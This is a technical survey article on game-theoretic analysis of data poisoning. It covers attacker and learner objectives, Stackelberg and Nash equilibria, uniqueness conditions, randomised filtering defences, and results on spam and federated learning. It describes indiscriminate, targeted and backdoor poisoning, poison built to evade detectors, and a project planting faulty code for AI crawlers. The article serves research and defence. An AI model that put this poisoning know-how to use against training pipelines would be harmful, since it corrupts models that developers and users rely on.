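# Equilibria and Learning Dynamics When an Adversary Chooses Training Data

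## The two players, their losses and the order of moves

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a machine-learning model through its training data. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data and can insert or modify samples there. Researchers demonstrated the earliest attacks in the 2000s, on computer-security tools such as spam filters. Concern has spread since then, partly because developers now gather training data from the open web, where anyone can publish.

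Researchers often describe training on corrupted data as a game, because how well the learner and the attacker each do depends on what the other does. The learner chooses the model, and the attacker chooses some or all of the data. The game may not have an equilibrium, which is a pair of choices that neither player would change. Even if it has one, step-by-step training methods may never reach it. Whether an equilibrium exists and whether training reaches it depend on what each player controls, what each wants, and who moves first.

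### Training as minimisation

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $w$. Each training example has an input $x$ (an image, say, or an email turned into word counts) and a label $y$. A loss function $\ell(w;x,y)$ returns a large number when the model's output for $x$ is far from $y$. The learner averages this over a training set $D$ of $n$ examples and looks for weights that make the average small:

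$$L(D,w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i).$$

The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_w L$ is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The learner therefore repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, using the update $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla_w L(D,w_t)$ with a small step size $\eta$.

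Second derivatives measure how fast the slope changes. Together they form a matrix, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. With a single weight and the loss $\tfrac{a}{2}w^2$, the slope is $aw$ and the second derivative is $a$, so each gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ is positive and $\eta$ is below $2/a$, the weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If $a$ is negative, zero is a peak and the same steps move the weight away from it. Much of the theory of learning in games extends this calculation to the case where the other player keeps changing the slope.

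Learners often add a penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, to the training loss. This is ridge regularisation (also called Tikhonov regularisation), and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero and adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction.

As a small example of poisoning, suppose the learner summarises a set of measurements with one number $w$, with loss $\tfrac12(x_i-w)^2$ for each measurement $x_i$. The gradient is $w$ minus the average measurement, so gradient descent converges to the average, or to the average divided by $1+\lambda$ if there is a ridge penalty. Now suppose 99 honest measurements average 0 and an attacker adds a 100th with value 10. The learner ends at 0.1 without a penalty and at 0.05 with $\lambda=1$. The penalty halves the attacker's influence, but it also halves any honest signal. If the honest measurements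 had averaged 4, the learner would have ended at about 2.

### What the attacker may change, and to what end

The attacker in that example added a point. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider this more realistic than perturbing existing examples, since the attacker only needs write access to a source from which the learner collects data. They measure the poisoning budget as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean training set, so an attacker facing $N$ clean examples may add $\varepsilon N$ of its own. Perturbing examples the learner already holds is a stronger power because it normally requires breaking into the learner's database. However, someone who publishes data and does not want others to train on it can alter all of it before release, producing what the literature calls "unlearnable examples". The budget in this case is the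 distance each input may move, rather than a fraction of the training set.

In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the inputs as they are. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls this the most straightforward strategy, but finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, so attackers use heuristics. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters inputs slightly while the labels remain correct. NIST gives malware detection as a case where an attacker would have no other option, because although anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label.

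The risk of detection limits the attacker, since a learner who spots poisoned points can leave them out. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2026 paper on "antidistillation" (stopping others from training good models on the outputs of one's own model), describes poisoning attacks that must evade a detector the attacker expects the learner to run.

Cinà and colleagues illustrate the attacker's main aims with a classifier of street signs. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error on ordinary inputs, so that the classifier reads stop signs in general as speed limits. A targeted attack leaves the classifier working but makes it misread one particular stop sign. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, so that the classifier reads any stop sign with the patch as a speed limit and reads all others correctly. Security researchers class indiscriminate attacks as attacks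 on availability, because they make the system useless to everyone, and the other two as attacks on integrity.

All this happens before or during training. An attacker can also wait until the model is finished and then alter its inputs, which NIST calls evasion. Evasion is a different game because the weights no longer change in response. Adversarial training, however, makes evasion part of training again, because the learner trains on inputs altered in this way. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, since someone has to show the trigger to the finished model.

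### Two objectives, or one shared loss

Write $D_c$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the attacker's points and $V$ for a separate set of clean validation data. The learner, who cannot tell the two sources apart, minimises

$$L(D_c\cup D_p,\,w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

An indiscriminate attacker wants the resulting weights to do badly on clean data, so it maximises $L(V,w)$. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues instead have the attacker *minimise* $L(V,w)+L(V_t,w)$, where $V_t$ holds the target inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to receive. The formula for a backdoor attack is the same, except that the inputs in $V_t$ carry the trigger. Targeted and backdoor attackers share the learner's interest in good performance on clean data, since the learner will deploy a model that works well.

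The mathematics gets much simpler if both players have the same loss, which one minimises and the other maximises:

$$\max_{D_p}\,\min_{w}\;L(D_c\cup D_p,\,w).$$

This is the zero-sum case, where one player's loss is the other's gain. The attacker now maximises the *training* loss, which includes the loss on its own points, so it can score well by adding points that no model could fit, whether or not they damage performance on anything else. Lu and colleagues saw this in practice. With a budget of 3% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a zero-sum attack left a convolutional network (the usual architecture for images) at 99.55% accuracy, slightly above the 99.13% it reached on clean data. Their own attack, which used the separate validation objective, reduced accuracy to 98.02%.

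Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object to the zero-sum assumption. A fraudster wants to profit from phished accounts, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without blocking real mail. A learner that prepares for an opponent with exactly opposed interests may therefore lose accuracy unnecessarily. In their model, the adversary has its own loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance it moves each input, which works as a soft version of a poisoning budget. The zero-sum model is still useful because weights that keep the learner's loss below some level against an exactly opposed opponent also keep it below that level against every other opponent with the same powers.

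### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Let $x$ now stand for everything the attacker chooses, $f(x,w)$ for the learner's loss and $a(x,w)$ for the attacker's payoff. A pair $(x^*,w^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing its own choice alone:

$$f(x^*,w^*)\le f(x^*,w)\ \text{ for all } w,\qquad a(x^*,w^*)\ge a(x,w^*)\ \text{ for all } x .$$

If the inequalities hold only for choices near $x^*$ and $w^*$, the equilibrium is local. This is the natural concept when both players move at once.

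In ordinary indiscriminate poisoning, however, any dataset paired with the weights that fit it best is a Nash equilibrium, even if the dataset contains no effective poison. The attacker's payoff $L(V,w)$ contains the weights but not the poisoned points, so the points affect it only through the learner's response. Nash equilibrium holds the weights fixed when the attacker considers changing the data, which leaves the attacker indifferent between all datasets. Lu and colleagues encounter the same problem in computation, because when the attacker takes plain gradient steps on its own objective, the gradient is zero.

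The Stackelberg equilibrium, which takes its name from an economist's model of competing firms, builds this in. One player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the choice and replies as well as it can. The leader foresees the reply. With the attacker leading, the game is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

$$\max_{D_p}\;L\big(V,\,w^*(D_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(D_p)\in\arg\min_{w}\;L(D_c\cup D_p,\,w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

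In the example with 100 measurements, the inner problem is solved by $w^*(z)=z/\big(100(1+\lambda)\big)$ when the attacker's point has value $z$. The loss on clean data grows with the square of $w^*$, so the attacker pushes $z$ as far from zero as its budget allows. If nothing limits $z$, the attacker has no best choice and the game has no equilibrium.

The definition is harder to apply when training has several equally good solutions, because the leader's payoff then depends on which one the follower picks. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) have the leader judge each move by whichever of the follower's best replies is worst for the leader, whereas Lu and colleagues write the problem with a single reply. The leader must also be able to predict the reply. To improve its poisoned points by gradient steps, it needs the total gradient,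 which accounts for how retraining will shift the weights. Computing this gradient requires a fair amount of knowledge about the learner's model and data. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute model on similar data, prepare the poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real learner.

Either player can move first, and the order can matter a lot. Suppose the attacker supplies the only measurement $x$, the learner chooses $w$, and both must lie between $-1$ and $1$. The learner minimises the loss $\tfrac12(x-w)^2$ and the attacker maximises it. If the attacker goes first, the learner sets $w=x$ and the loss is 0. If the learner goes first, its safest choice is $w=0$, the attacker answers with $1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $\tfrac12$. If they move simultaneously, no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium. The loss is convex in $x$, so the attacker's best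 response is always at an end of the range, but once the learner matches that value, the attacker does better by switching to the other end.

An equilibrium does exist if the players may randomise. The attacker chooses $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the learner plays 0, and neither can improve on an average loss of $\tfrac12$. This is a mixed equilibrium, as opposed to a pure one. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) derives the conditions for each kind in a game where cars train a model jointly, an attacker decides whether to poison and a defender decides whether to pay for protection. Let an attack cost $c_A$ and earn $r_A$ against an undefended system but only $r_D$ against a defended one, let defence cost $c_D$, and let $\Delta=r_A-r_D$ be what defence saves. If $c_A\le r_D$ and $c_D\le\Delta$, attacking and defending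 is a pure equilibrium. If $c_A\ge r_A$, it is a pure equilibrium for neither side to act. Defending without an attack is never an equilibrium, because the defender could save $c_D$ by not defending. When $r_D<c_A<r_A$ and defence costs less than it saves, the attacker prefers to attack only if the system is undefended, and the defender prefers to defend only if there is an attack. The only equilibrium is then mixed. The defender is indifferent between its two moves when the attack probability is $c_D/\Delta$, so attacks become more frequent as defence becomes more expensive.

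### Which order fits which situation

For data scraped from the web, the attacker moves first. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that in January 2026 a group calling its project Poison Fountain began giving website owners links to faulty computer code, to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Whoever publishes such material commits to it before training starts. The developer then trains on everything the crawler collected or filters some of it out. But the publisher lacks the foresight of a textbook leader, because it has little idea what the developer's model or filters will be.

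Brückner and Scheffer think this order makes little sense for an adversary, because the data generator would disclose its plans before the learner commits. Lu and colleagues call both orders realistic. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Brückner and Scheffer have in mind spam written after the filter is in use, which no spammer announces in advance. A poisoner has to reveal its data earlier, since poison works only if it reaches the learner before or during training.

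The learner moves first when it fixes something that the attacker can study. The standard case is a spam filter in service, which senders probe, rewriting their messages until they get through. In data poisoning, the learner commits to a training procedure, including any rule for discarding suspicious points. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) fixes the defence and then computes an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Its results also show how a learner can lose the benefit of its commitment. On a task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, the limit was 7% error when the defender's rule for removing outliers did not depend on the poisoned data. When the defender had to estimate the rule from the data it was cleaning, an attacker with a 30% budget could distort the rule, and error rose to 40%.

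Simultaneous play fits cases where neither side can observe the other's choice in time. Brückner and Scheffer are wary of relying on it. They argue that a learner does well by playing its part of a Nash equilibrium if the adversary is rational and plays its part too, there is only one equilibrium, and the adversary knows nothing about the model beforehand. An adversary who can send test queries violates the last condition. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the effect of such knowledge, though for evasion rather than poisoning, by letting a defender either hide or disclose whether its image classifier is protected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a pure equilibrium existed, and the attacker cut accuracy by 29.47 percentage points with or without disclosure. On the larger ImageNet, the game without disclosure had only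 a mixed equilibrium, in which the defender ran the unprotected model about a fifth of the time. A defender who has to announce one definite choice loses that unpredictability.

The order of moves also affects whether a larger family of models can hurt the learner. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove that it cannot when the learner moves first, since the learner can ignore the extra models. When the learner moves second, or both players move at once, the opponent adjusts to the larger family, and the learner can end up worse off than with a smaller one. For simultaneous games, their theorem requires an equilibrium from which some joint change would benefit both players. No such equilibrium exists in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the harm remains possible in games where the attacker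 has a goal other than maximizing the learner's loss.

### Early game models

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set up the first well-known game of this family, between a spam filter and a spammer who incurs a cost for each change to a message. The spammer alters the messages the filter classifies rather than its training data, so the game would now be called evasion. They proved that a Nash equilibrium always exists when every change either has unit cost or is impossible. They expected computing one to be infeasible in general, because the number of available strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features. Instead, they had the players take turns, each responding to the other's last move.

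Attacks on training data itself appeared two years later. According to NIST, the first was a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, while the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) credits Barreno and colleagues, who were working on the security of learning systems at the same time. In 2009 Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the adversary moves first and perturbs the whole training set. They searched for a solution using a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps the better ones. Their 2010 paper, *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, instead used convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and are far easier to optimise.

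Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) introduced a gradient-based attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find, and its optimal solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves a little. Biggio and colleagues differentiated the conditions that define this optimum to calculate how retraining would respond to a small change in the attack point, then moved the point in the direction that increased the validation loss. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, which they called generally unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single added point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an ordinary image whose label had been flipped. Flipping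 the label alone raised the error much less than the full attack, in which the gradient steps gradually reshaped the image, for instance straightening the foot of a 7 until it resembled a 1.

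## Theorems on whether an equilibrium exists and is unique

### Existence by a fixed-point argument

A Nash equilibrium is guaranteed to exist under two conditions. First, each player chooses from a set that is compact (bounded and including its own edges) and convex (containing the straight line between any two of its points). Second, each player's cost varies continuously with both choices and is convex in that player's own choice. The learner's cost is $f(x,w)$, as before, and the attacker's cost is $b(x,w)=-a(x,w)$, the negative of its payoff.

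To prove that an equilibrium exists, suppose the weights lie in a compact, convex set and the attacker responds to weights $w$ with inputs $x(w)$ that vary continuously with $w$. Let $h(w)$ be the set of weights that fit those inputs best. At an equilibrium, $w^*$ belongs to $h(w^*)$, so the learner gains nothing by retraining on the attacker's response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point if every $h(w)$ is non-empty and convex and if a limit of best replies is itself a best reply. The sets are non-empty because a continuous loss on a compact set has a minimum, and convex because the minimisers of a convex loss form a convex set. The limit condition follows from Berge's maximum theorem. If the attacker has several best replies, the same argument works on pairs $(x,w)$.

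Such an equilibrium need not give the learner its lowest possible loss, because a different model could lead the attacker to choose less harmful data. Suppose the attacker responds to $w$ with $x=1+w/2$, and the learner's loss is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2+\tfrac12x^2$, where the second term is the harm that extreme inputs cause even when the model fits them well. For any fixed $x$, the learner's best choice is $w=x$, so the equilibrium is $w=x=2$, with a loss of 2. If the learner had instead committed to $w=0$, the attacker would have responded with $x=1$, and the loss would have been 1.

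In data poisoning, the condition most likely to fail is the convexity of the attacker's cost. An attacker who maximises a convex loss has a concave cost, which is why the matching game of the previous section, with loss $\tfrac12(x-w)^2$, has no pure equilibrium. Adding a penalty on movement, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}x^2$, to the attacker's cost can restore convexity. The second derivative of the cost with respect to $x$ is then $\rho-1$, and the pair $x=w=0$ is an equilibrium when $\rho \ge 1$. Another solution is to give the attacker a goal with a convex cost, such as pulling predictions towards a target, instead of the exact reverse of the learner's goal.

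Neural networks also fail the theorem's conditions on the learner's side, because their loss is not convex in the weights. For them the theorem neither guarantees an equilibrium nor rules one out. Even simpler models can fall outside it. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) requires only quasi-convex costs, which may flatten or bend as long as they have a single valley. The paper warns that its existence proof covers an attacker who moves points in the space of features the model computes. If the attacker moves the raw inputs instead, its cost is no longer quasi-convex for many nonlinear kernels (functions that compute such features implicitly), and the proof does not apply.

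### When there is only one equilibrium

Even when an equilibrium is known to exist, there may be several, and a player has to know which one to prepare for. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* that if a game has two equilibria and the players choose strategies from different ones, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both.

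The usual test for uniqueness goes back to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Stack the learner's gradient $\nabla_w f$ on top of the attacker's gradient $\nabla_x b$ and call the result $g(u)$, where $u=(w,x)$ holds both choices. The equilibrium is unique if, for any two different points $u$ and $v$,

$$\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^{\top}(u-v)>0 .$$

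To see why, suppose two different points $u$ and $v$ were both equilibria. At $u$ no player can lower its cost by moving towards $v$, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge 0$. Likewise $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(u)-g(v))^\top(u-v)\le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

Differentiating $g$ gives the game Jacobian,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla^2_{ww}f & \nabla^2_{wx}f\\[2pt] \nabla^2_{xw}b & \nabla^2_{xx}b\end{pmatrix},$$

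and the condition holds if $J$ is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $z^\top Jz>0$ for every non-zero vector $z$. One may first multiply each player's gradient by a fixed positive number, which changes nobody's best reply. Rosen also proved that when both players follow their gradients continuously, play in a strictly concave game converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, a stronger property than local stability.

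With one weight and one input, $J$ has four entries. Positive definiteness then requires both players' own curvatures to be positive, and

$$f_{ww}\,b_{xx}>\Big(\frac{f_{wx}+b_{xw}}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

The left side measures the curvature of each player's cost in its own choice, and the right side measures how strongly the players' choices affect each other. In a zero-sum game $b=-f$, so the two cross terms cancel and the players' own curvatures are enough for uniqueness. When the players' interests partly align, the cross terms add up, which can make uniqueness harder to guarantee than in a zero-sum game.

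### How much regularisation uniqueness needs

Brückner and colleagues turned Rosen's test into a condition that practitioners can check for linear models. Their learner is a spam filter that scores each email by $w^\top x_i$, with a positive score meaning spam. Their attacker is a single "data generator" representing all senders, honest and dishonest, who changes the emails that arrive after training. Brückner and colleagues model this change by transforming the training sample and having the learner fit the result. The mathematics is therefore still that of a learner fitting inputs that an opponent has changed, but the experiments concern evasion rather than poisoning.

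If $x_i$ is the moved version of email $i$, the two costs are

$$f=\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}(w^\top x_i,y_i)+\rho_{-1}\Omega_{-1}(w),\qquad b=\sum_i c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w^\top x_i,y_i)+\rho_{+1}\Omega_{+1}(x).$$

The subscript $-1$ marks the learner and $+1$ the data generator. Each player assigns each email a positive importance $c$, and each player's values of $c$ sum to 1. $\Omega_{-1}$ is a penalty on the learner's weights, and $\Omega_{+1}$ is a penalty on moving emails away from their original form. Their strengths are $\rho_{-1}$ and $\rho_{+1}$. An equilibrium exists by the fixed-point argument if the losses are convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and the choice sets are compact and convex.

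For uniqueness, Brückner and colleagues split the game Jacobian into three matrices:

$$J=J_{\text{curv}}+J_{\text{slope}}+J_{\text{rest}} .$$

$J_{\text{curv}}$ contains the second derivatives of the losses. $J_{\text{slope}}$ has the minimum curvature of each player's penalty on its diagonal and the first derivatives of the losses off the diagonal. $J_{\text{rest}}$ contains the penalties' curvature beyond their minimum, so it is always positive semidefinite. If all three matrices are positive semidefinite and at least one is positive definite, their sum is positive definite.

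The curvature matrix needs a special assumption: both losses must have the same second derivative at every score. With this assumption, and after rescaling the gradients by the ratios $c_{-1,i}/c_{+1,i}$, the matrix satisfies

$$z^\top J_{\text{curv}}\,z=\sum_i c_{-1,i}\,\ell''_{-1,i}\,\big(z_0^\top x_i+z_i^\top w\big)^2\ge 0,$$

where $z_0$ is a change in the weights and $z_i$ a change in email $i$. The sum is zero for $z_0=-w$ and $z_i=x_i$, that is, when the weights shrink and the inputs grow in the same proportion. If $w$ becomes $(1-t)w$ and $x_i$ becomes $(1+t)x_i$, the score changes only by the factor $1-t^2$, which for small $t$ is almost nothing. The losses depend on $w$ and $x_i$ only through the score, so their curvature cannot hold the players in place along this direction, however sharply curved they are. The penalties have to do it.

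How strong the penalties must be follows from $J_{\text{slope}}$, by the same kind of comparison as in the case of one weight and one input. It is positive definite if

$$\rho_{-1}\,\rho_{+1}>\tau^2\,\frac{c_{-1}^{\top}c_{+1}}{\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1}},\qquad \tau=\sup\tfrac12\,\big|\ell'_{-1}+\ell'_{+1}\big| .$$

Here $\lambda_{-1}$ and $\lambda_{+1}$ are the smallest eigenvalues of the two penalties' Hessians, which measure each penalty's curvature in its flattest direction. The product $c_{-1}^\top c_{+1}$ is large when both players care about the same few emails. The number $\tau$ is half the maximum, over all possible emails and labels, of the sum of the two losses' slopes.

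Logistic regression with a ridge penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and a movement penalty equal to half the average squared distance has $\lambda_{-1}=1$, $\lambda_{+1}=1/n$ and $\tau<1$. If all $n$ emails count equally, $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\ge 1$ is sufficient for any number of emails. To meet this condition, a learner must regularise heavily when its opponent is penalised little for changing data (small $\rho_{+1}$).

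The slopes show why regularisation is needed. For spam, the learner wants a high score and the sender a low one, so their slopes partly cancel and the sum stays between $-1$ and $1$. For legitimate email, both want a low score, and the sum can approach 2. The emails on which the players agree therefore determine $\tau$.

A single legitimate email with one feature, originally 0, is enough to produce several equilibria. Both players have the loss $\log(1+e^{wx})$, the learner adds $\tfrac{\rho_{-1}}{2}w^2$ and the sender adds $\tfrac{\rho_{+1}}{2}x^2$. Write $s=1/(1+e^{-wx})$ for the slope of the loss. The equilibrium conditions are

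$$s\,x+\rho_{-1}w=0,\qquad s\,w+\rho_{+1}x=0,$$

so either $w=x=0$ or $s^2=\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$. In the latter case $w$ and $x$ have opposite signs, which makes $s$ less than $\tfrac12$. The game therefore has three equilibria if $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}<\tfrac14$ and one otherwise. With both strengths at 0.1, the extra equilibria are at about $(w,x)=(1.48,-1.48)$ and $(-1.48,1.48)$. Each gives both players a loss of 0.11 before penalties. If the learner plays its part of one and the sender its part of the other, the loss is 2.30 for both.

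In this example, the theorem's bound is four times stricter than necessary. It uses the steepest slope anywhere, which is close to 1, whereas the slope at a score of zero is $\tfrac12$. Failing to satisfy the bound therefore does not prove that there are several equilibria.

### The equal-curvature assumption and a flawed proof

Brückner and colleagues call the equal-curvature requirement a crucial restriction. It holds if the loss is logistic and one player's loss mirrors the other's, $\ell(z)$ against $\ell(-z)$. It fails in a zero-sum game with a curved loss because the players' second derivatives have opposite signs. The players may still give the same email different weights, provided the penalty for moving one email does not depend on the others.

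Rota Bulò and colleagues prove a version that does not need equal curvature. It requires the minimum total curvature of the learner's cost function, multiplied by that of the attacker's, to exceed the largest squared strength of the averaged cross terms. In this version the cross terms contain the loss curvature multiplied by $w$ and $x$, so the required penalties can grow with the range of weights and inputs the players may use.

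The 2012 theorem replaced an earlier one. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had announced conditions for a unique equilibrium, and Kanzow later found an error in the proof. The proof split the Jacobian into two matrices whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts and concluded that the sum has the same property. This does not follow. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

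have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and $-8$. Positive definiteness, by contrast, does carry over to sums, and the corrected proof relies on it.

### Tests on email

To check the bound, Brückner and colleagues drew 400 emails in each of ten repetitions, solved for the equilibrium of the logistic game with two algorithms started at random, and measured the distance between the two sets of weights. When $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}$ was 1 or 2, the algorithms agreed to within numerical precision. They still agreed when the product was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. At the two smallest settings, some runs failed to converge or began to settle on different equilibria. The article's text gives these settings as violations by factors of 8 and 16, but the plot's legend gives $2^{-4}$ and $2^{-6}$, which would be factors of 16 and 64. In either case, the bound was sufficient for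 uniqueness but stricter than necessary, as in the example with one email.

They then asked whether playing the equilibrium helps. A learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, and a simulated sender computed its equilibrium changes from a separate sample of the same size. The score is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged emails that really are spam and the share of spam that the filter flags. These are the averages over 100 repetitions for logistic regression and its equilibrium counterpart:

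| Email collection | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attack | Equilibrium model, no attack | Equilibrium model, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (public benchmark) | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the service provider's email, the equilibrium model loses 0.033 when nobody attacks and gains 0.013 when the sender plays its equilibrium strategy, so it is a poor choice unless attacks are common. On the mailing lists, it loses 0.003 and gains 0.018. The simulated sender also behaves exactly as the model assumes, which favours the equilibrium model.

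A test on later email avoids that problem. The researchers trained the models on old messages and then tested them on newer ones in order of date. Across the four collections, equilibrium logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and it was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only a few months. Solving for the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

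The experiments also suggest that a learner may be unable to tell whether its own game satisfies the bound. The learner chooses $\rho_{-1}$ but has to estimate $\rho_{+1}$, which describes how reluctant the opponent is to change its data. When Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_{+1}$ from the most recent training emails, it had almost no effect on performance on those emails, so they could not determine its value from the data.

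Rota Bulò and colleagues doubt that the learner should try to meet a uniqueness condition. This requires raising $\rho_{-1}$, $\rho_{+1}$ or both. Raising $\rho_{-1}$ restricts the learner, and raising $\rho_{+1}$ restricts the simulated attacker so much that the learner gains little from training against it. Either change may leave the boundary around legitimate data too loose. They therefore kept a standard support vector machine, which does not penalize the constant term, and gave up the guarantee of a single equilibrium.

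Another way to get a unique equilibrium is to change the game. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) studies several learners who fit linear regressions at the same time and one attacker who then alters the test data to pull all their predictions towards a target. The attacker is penalised for moving the data, which gives it exactly one best reply, and the paper derives a formula for it. The learners' resulting objectives are intractable, so the paper replaces them with upper bounds. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which all learners choose the same model, and it can be found by convex optimisation. This guarantee applies only to the simplified game, and the original may behave differently.

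### Games with only mixed equilibria

If the players may randomise over all their options, an equilibrium exists whenever the choice sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, even without convexity. Poisoning games with a filter don't meet the continuity condition, because a poisoned point has its full effect just inside the filter's limit and no effect just outside it.

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) analyses such a game. The defender discards every training point farther than a radius $\theta$ from the centre of the data, and the attacker decides how far out to place its poison points. Poison points farther out do more damage if they survive. A smaller $\theta$ removes more poison but also more honest data. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's gain is the damage from surviving poison plus the harm from lost honest data.

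Ou and Samavi announce a proof that no pure equilibrium exists, meaning one in which each player commits to a single choice, though in their proposition they call one only "very unlikely". If the attacker places its points right at the filter's edge, the defender tightens the filter to just inside them, and the attacker moves its points inwards in turn. Eventually further tightening would harm the defender more by removing honest data than it would help by removing poison, so the defender opens the filter wide and the attacker moves back out. The exception is a coincidence in which the distance at which poison stops being harmful equals the distance at which tightening stops being worthwhile.

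They then prove that a mixed equilibrium exists and describe the defender's strategy in it, which is to draw the filter's radius at random from several values. The damage a point can do at distance $\theta$, multiplied by the probability that the filter's radius is at least $\theta$, must be the same for every value $\theta$ in the mix. The attacker is then indifferent between placing a point far out, where it is more harmful but less likely to survive the filter, and placing it closer in.

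Ou and Samavi tested random filtering on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, using a support vector machine and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. The model was 85.6% accurate when the defence removed either 5.8% or 15.7% of the points, with roughly equal probability. Accuracy rose to 86.1% with a mix of three filters, which removed 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3%. Both mixes beat every fixed filter tested, and using more than three filters made little difference. The comparison assumes that the attacker knows a fixed filter exactly but knows only the probabilities of a random one, so the gain measures the benefit of keeping the final draw secret.

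Rota Bulò and colleagues use a narrower form of randomisation. Their players choose the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the weights or altered inputs are drawn. Since the players cannot use arbitrary distributions, Rota Bulò and colleagues still have to assume quasi-convex expected costs to prove that an equilibrium exists. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier, their method did about as well as the equilibrium support vector machine of Brückner and colleagues at distinguishing the digits 1 and 3, and better at distinguishing 6 and 7.

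Research on federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and combine the resulting models, includes simpler games about whether to attack at all. In the vehicle game described in the previous section, an attack succeeds with probability $r_A$ against an undefended system and $r_D$ against a defended one, so defence lowers the probability by $\Delta=r_A-r_D$. Besides the equilibria already mentioned, *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* derives one in which the attacker attacks and the defender does nothing, which occurs when the attack costs at most $r_A$ and defence costs at least $\Delta$. Together, these equilibria cover all combinations of costs, divided into four regions.

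In the mixed region the defender protects the system with probability $(r_A-c_A)/\Delta$, where $c_A$ is the cost of attacking. With $r_A=0.8$, $r_D=0.1$, $c_A=0.3$ and a defence cost of 0.14, the attacker attacks 20% of the time, the defender defends about 71% of the time, and the attacker's average profit is zero. If $c_A$ rises to 0.45, the defender defends only half the time, but the attacker still attacks 20% of the time, because the attack probability is the defence cost divided by $\Delta$, which does not depend on $c_A$.

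The paper says its defence shifts the game towards equilibria without attacks, but its formulas support a weaker conclusion. A better defence widens the range of attack costs for which the equilibrium is mixed, and makes attacks rarer within that range. Attacks stop altogether only if they cost more than $r_A$, the success rate against an undefended system, and a better defence does not change $r_A$.

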